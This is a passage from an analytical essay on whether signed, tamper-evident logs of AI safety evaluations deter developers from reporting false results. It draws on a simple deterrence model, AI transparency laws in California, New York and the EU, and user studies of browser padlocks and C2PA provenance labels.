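A simple model shows when this is enough to deter a lie. Let $G$ be what the developer gains from a false entry, such as an earlier release without extra safeguards. Let $L$ be what it loses if someone exposes the lie, and $p$ the chance of that happening. A false entry pays if

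$$G > pL, \qquad p = a \times r$$

Here $a$ is the chance that someone checks the entry against outside evidence, and $r$ is the chance that the record is still intact and attributable to the developer when they do. A log raises $r$ but doesn't make anyone check.

Suppose the loss is ten times the gain, so a false entry is no longer worthwhile once $p$ passes 0.1. Suppose also that the log raises $r$ from 0.5 to 1, which slightly overstates its effect because a developer could still blame a stolen key.

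| Chance of a check ($a$) | $p$ without the log | $p$ with the log | Does a false entry pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes, with or without the log |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Only without the log |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | No, with or without the log |

With these numbers, the log changes the developer's decision only if $a$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. If checks are rarer, the developer still gains by lying even with a perfect log, and if they are more common, it already has enough reason to be honest without the log.

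The numbers are invented, but medicine's trial registries are a real case of good records that few people compare with the published results.

Permanence may also raise $a$, because the chances of a check add up over time. With a 2% chance of a check each year, the chance of at least one in six years is about 11%, just past the break-even point. This works only if the transcripts or witnesses are still available after six years, and if the people who decide in March care about a loss that may come after they have left the company.

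### Three ways around the model

A developer can make a false entry much harder to disprove by wording it vaguely. Instead of "24 of 200 solved", it could log "evaluated under our safety framework; no significant concerns". If the vaguer wording halves the chance that a check exposes the lie, $p$ falls from 0.15 back to 0.075, which cancels the log's whole effect. The log's operator can prevent some of this by requiring every entry to include a score, a hash of the checkpoint, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.

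The model also assumes that the developer knows which of its entries are false. Suppose that 5% of its honest entries turn out to be wrong, and that outsiders punish those as harshly as lies. At $a = 0.15$, the expected cost of each honest entry is

$$0.05 \times 0.15 \times 10G = 0.075G$$

which is twice what it would be without the log. Over 100 entries this comes to $7.5G$, and a developer that is free to choose might decide to keep no log at all. Outsiders can reduce this cost by going easier on errors that the developer finds and corrects itself. The risk is that a developer about to be caught will log a "correction" the day before.

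Finally, people who would have edited a record later may lie at the start instead. The hypothetical set of 1,000 records contained 80 that were false when written and 40 that someone falsified later. Suppose that, because of a log, half of those 40 forgers leave the true record alone and the other half enter the false number on day one. The set then contains 100 false records, or 10%, and all of them pass. That is better than the 12% without a log but worse than the 8.3% that would remain if forgers didn't adapt.

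### What the law adds to the loss

A law against false safety statements can raise $L$, and protection for whistleblowers can raise $a$. California's Senate Bill 53 does some of both. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

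The ban covers misleading statements, so it might apply to the developer that ran its test five times and reported only the lowest score. "24 of 200 solved" was true, but a court might still find it misleading. The ban doesn't limit where or to whom the statement is made, so a court might also apply it to a log entry, not just a published report.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This would probably protect a developer that had good reason to believe its test machines were offline. A dishonest developer could also claim good faith, but a log could help its opponents rebut that. If the developer had logged a hash of run D's transcripts on 1 March, it could hardly claim in court that it learned about that run's higher score only after publishing the 24.

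The penalty is small for a large developer, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 18 hours of sales. If the chance of exposure is 0.15, the expected penalty is at most $150,000, so the fine alone would not deter a developer that would gain more than that by releasing a model early. Lost customers and contracts would probably matter more.

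SB 53 does more for $a$. Employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years, and a logged hash could later confirm that it kept the original.

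Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

New York's RAISE Act similarly bans false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). The final version leaves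 out third-party audits and whistleblower protections (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), so it probably does less than California's law to get developers' statements checked.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a developer could lose much more, but in narrower circumstances. Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. This provision doesn't cover a false log entry that the Commission never asked about.

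These laws could also encourage vagueness. One objection on the forum LessWrong, in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, so they can't stay silent altogether, but the summaries can still be vague.

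### What shoppers see in a padlock

The opposite worry is that outsiders will assume a valid record is true. There is good evidence that people make a similar mistake with the padlock icon that web browsers long displayed next to a site's address, taking it as a sign that the site is honest. The padlock means only that the connection is secure, and a fraudulent shop can have one too.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar but legitimate online shop. Each person saw the shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, chosen at random.

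| Icon shown | Would probably continue with the order |
|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% |
| Settings icon | 53% |
| No icon | 50% |

At the end of the study, all participants were asked what a browser's padlock icon means. Only 11% gave the correct meaning, a secure connection, and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection plus other protections, and 30% expected only protections that the padlock doesn't provide. About half of all participants thought the padlock meant that entering data on the site was safe.

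Among participants who mentioned the padlock when explaining their judgement of the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The researchers couldn't assign people to misunderstand the padlock, so other differences between the two groups might explain the gap. They also warn that people may pay more attention to a padlock in a survey than they do while shopping.

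Google decided to replace the padlock in Chrome with the settings icon in 2023. In its announcement, quoted by Thurrott, Google cited the 11% figure and noted that the FBI and other organisations had published guidance that a lock icon doesn't show that a website is safe.

### What readers see in a provenance label

Provenance labels on pictures are a closer parallel to a safety log because they include a signed history. The best-known standard is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Cameras and editing software that follow it attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits.

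Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that provenance information describes a file's history, not whether the picture truthfully shows real events. They describe a demonstration in which Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. They call the truth of a picture its "authenticity", whereas archivists call a record authentic if it is what it is said to be, even if its contents are false. A reader who sees the word "authentic" in a log could easily misread it.

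Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people use such labels. They showed 595 people in the US and the UK a mock social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the claim attached to each picture or video.

The labels worked well against deceptive pictures that combined several sources. When people could see the editing history, their agreement with the attached claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But Feng and colleagues also marked the provenance of some items as "invalid". When an item with a true claim carried this mark, agreement fell by 1.24 points, although a faulty provenance record doesn't make a claim false. The researchers concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility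 of the content.

The error was much weaker in the other direction. When a normal label appeared on an item with a false claim, agreement fell by 0.25 points instead of rising. This may be because the label included details that gave people reason for doubt, which a log entry marked only "signature valid" would not do.

A larger experiment found that labels do increase trust. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway previews of news articles with ordinary photographs. Compared with no label, the most detailed label raised the images' credibility by 0.77 points and trust in the news outlet by 0.50 points, both on seven-point scales. A logo alone raised each by only about 0.1 points.

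Trattner and colleagues present this as good news for publishers. However, they generated some of the details themselves where the real ones weren't public, and used the same placeholder text for the edits. Participants couldn't tell which details were real, yet their trust still rose with the amount of detail. The experiment included no fake photographs, so it doesn't show whether a label would make people believe one.

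Warnings on some items can also make the others seem more credible. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with images that AI had made or altered. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a warning. The warnings reduced belief that the pictured events had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images, and increased it by about a fifth as much for unlabelled ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that people who saw labels on AI images became more susceptible to misleading posts with real, unlabelled photographs. Such a post is much like an authentic but false log entry, because it pairs a genuine photograph with a false claim.

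### "Cryptographic truth"

Companies that sell record-keeping tools sometimes use wording that invites this confusion. GLACIS's *Your model card says you ran safety evaluations. Can you prove it?* offers developers cryptographic evidence that their safety testing "happened". In the page's sample code, the customer supplies the prompt, the model's response, and the names of the model and the test. The software hashes the prompt and response on the customer's own machine, and outside witnesses timestamp and sign the result.

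This could show that the record existed by a certain date. But nothing in the sample checks whether the named model, or any model, produced the response. GLACIS still claims that "Tested on HarmBench" (a public safety benchmark) becomes "a checkable fact". Its page also compares the product, more accurately, to a notary who doesn't read the document.

Chainlink, which provides oracle services for blockchains, uses the grander term "cryptographic truth". *Cryptographic Truth* defines it as a form of computing and record-keeping that is more accurate, accessible, auditable and tamper-proof than the alternatives. Most of that definition concerns how well a system keeps its records, but the word "truth" suggests that the records are also accurate about the events they describe. One heading refers to a "Global Truth Machine". Chainlink says that oracles extend cryptographic truth to events outside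 the blockchain, but the records of those events can be no more accurate than the oracles' reports.

### From shoppers to regulators

The fact that 89% of Chrome users misread a padlock is weak evidence of how many regulators would misread a safety log. A regulator can take weeks, hire a cryptographer and ask for the transcripts, while a shopper glances at an icon for a moment. Golaszewski and colleagues warn that policymakers may trust C2PA too much, but they base this on the standard's flaws and misleading promotion, not on a study of policymakers.

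Some of the same confusion may still arise. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or perceived accuracy by level of education, so general schooling may not protect people much. Professionals also miss discrepancies they could find, as the editors of leading medical journals did with changed trial outcomes. A busy regulator might welcome a valid proof because it is easy to file and defend later.

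Misplaced trust would also weaken the log's effect on honesty. Suppose that before the log existed, there was a 15% chance that someone would check an entry against outside evidence. The log doubles $r$, but outsiders see the word "verified" and check less often, so $a$ falls to 7%. Then

$$p = 0.07 \times 1 = 0.07$$

which is slightly lower than the 0.075 before the log. If the log makes outsiders check less than half as often, it leaves a liar safer than before. And if they also believe its entries more readily, a false entry gains the developer more than it used to.

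### Wording that prevents the mistake

A log's published description should therefore state what nobody has checked as plainly as what the software has. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) draws the line well for pictures: credentials are evidence about how someone produced a file, while the event it shows and its caption still need independent corroboration. For the invented entry, the description could read:

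> The developer wrote and signed this entry. Nobody has changed it since 3 March. No outsider has checked the score, and the log may not include every run.

A fuller version should also state:

- who controls the signing key, and which outsiders hold fingerprints of the log;
- which events the developer has promised to log, and by when;
- where the transcripts are, who may see them and how long the developer will keep them;
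- who has checked the result, what evidence they used and what they could not see;
- what a failed check means, since a storage fault can cause one and it doesn't prove that the original result was false.

Renaming the label would probably not be enough. Feng and colleagues tried four names and three icon designs, and found no significant differences in trust, perceived accuracy or how well people thought they understood the label. Putting the explanation behind a click could even make people more trusting. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues found that Chrome's more detailed security panel reassured people about the shop, whichever icon they had seen before. The sentence "No outsider has checked the score" should appear next to "signature valid" wherever the log displays the entry.

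None of these studies tested such wording on regulators, but a regulator could easily test it on its own staff. It could give them a log in which every signature is valid and one entry lists a score of 24, along with transcripts that show a score of 44, and count how many staff open the transcripts before accepting the logged score.
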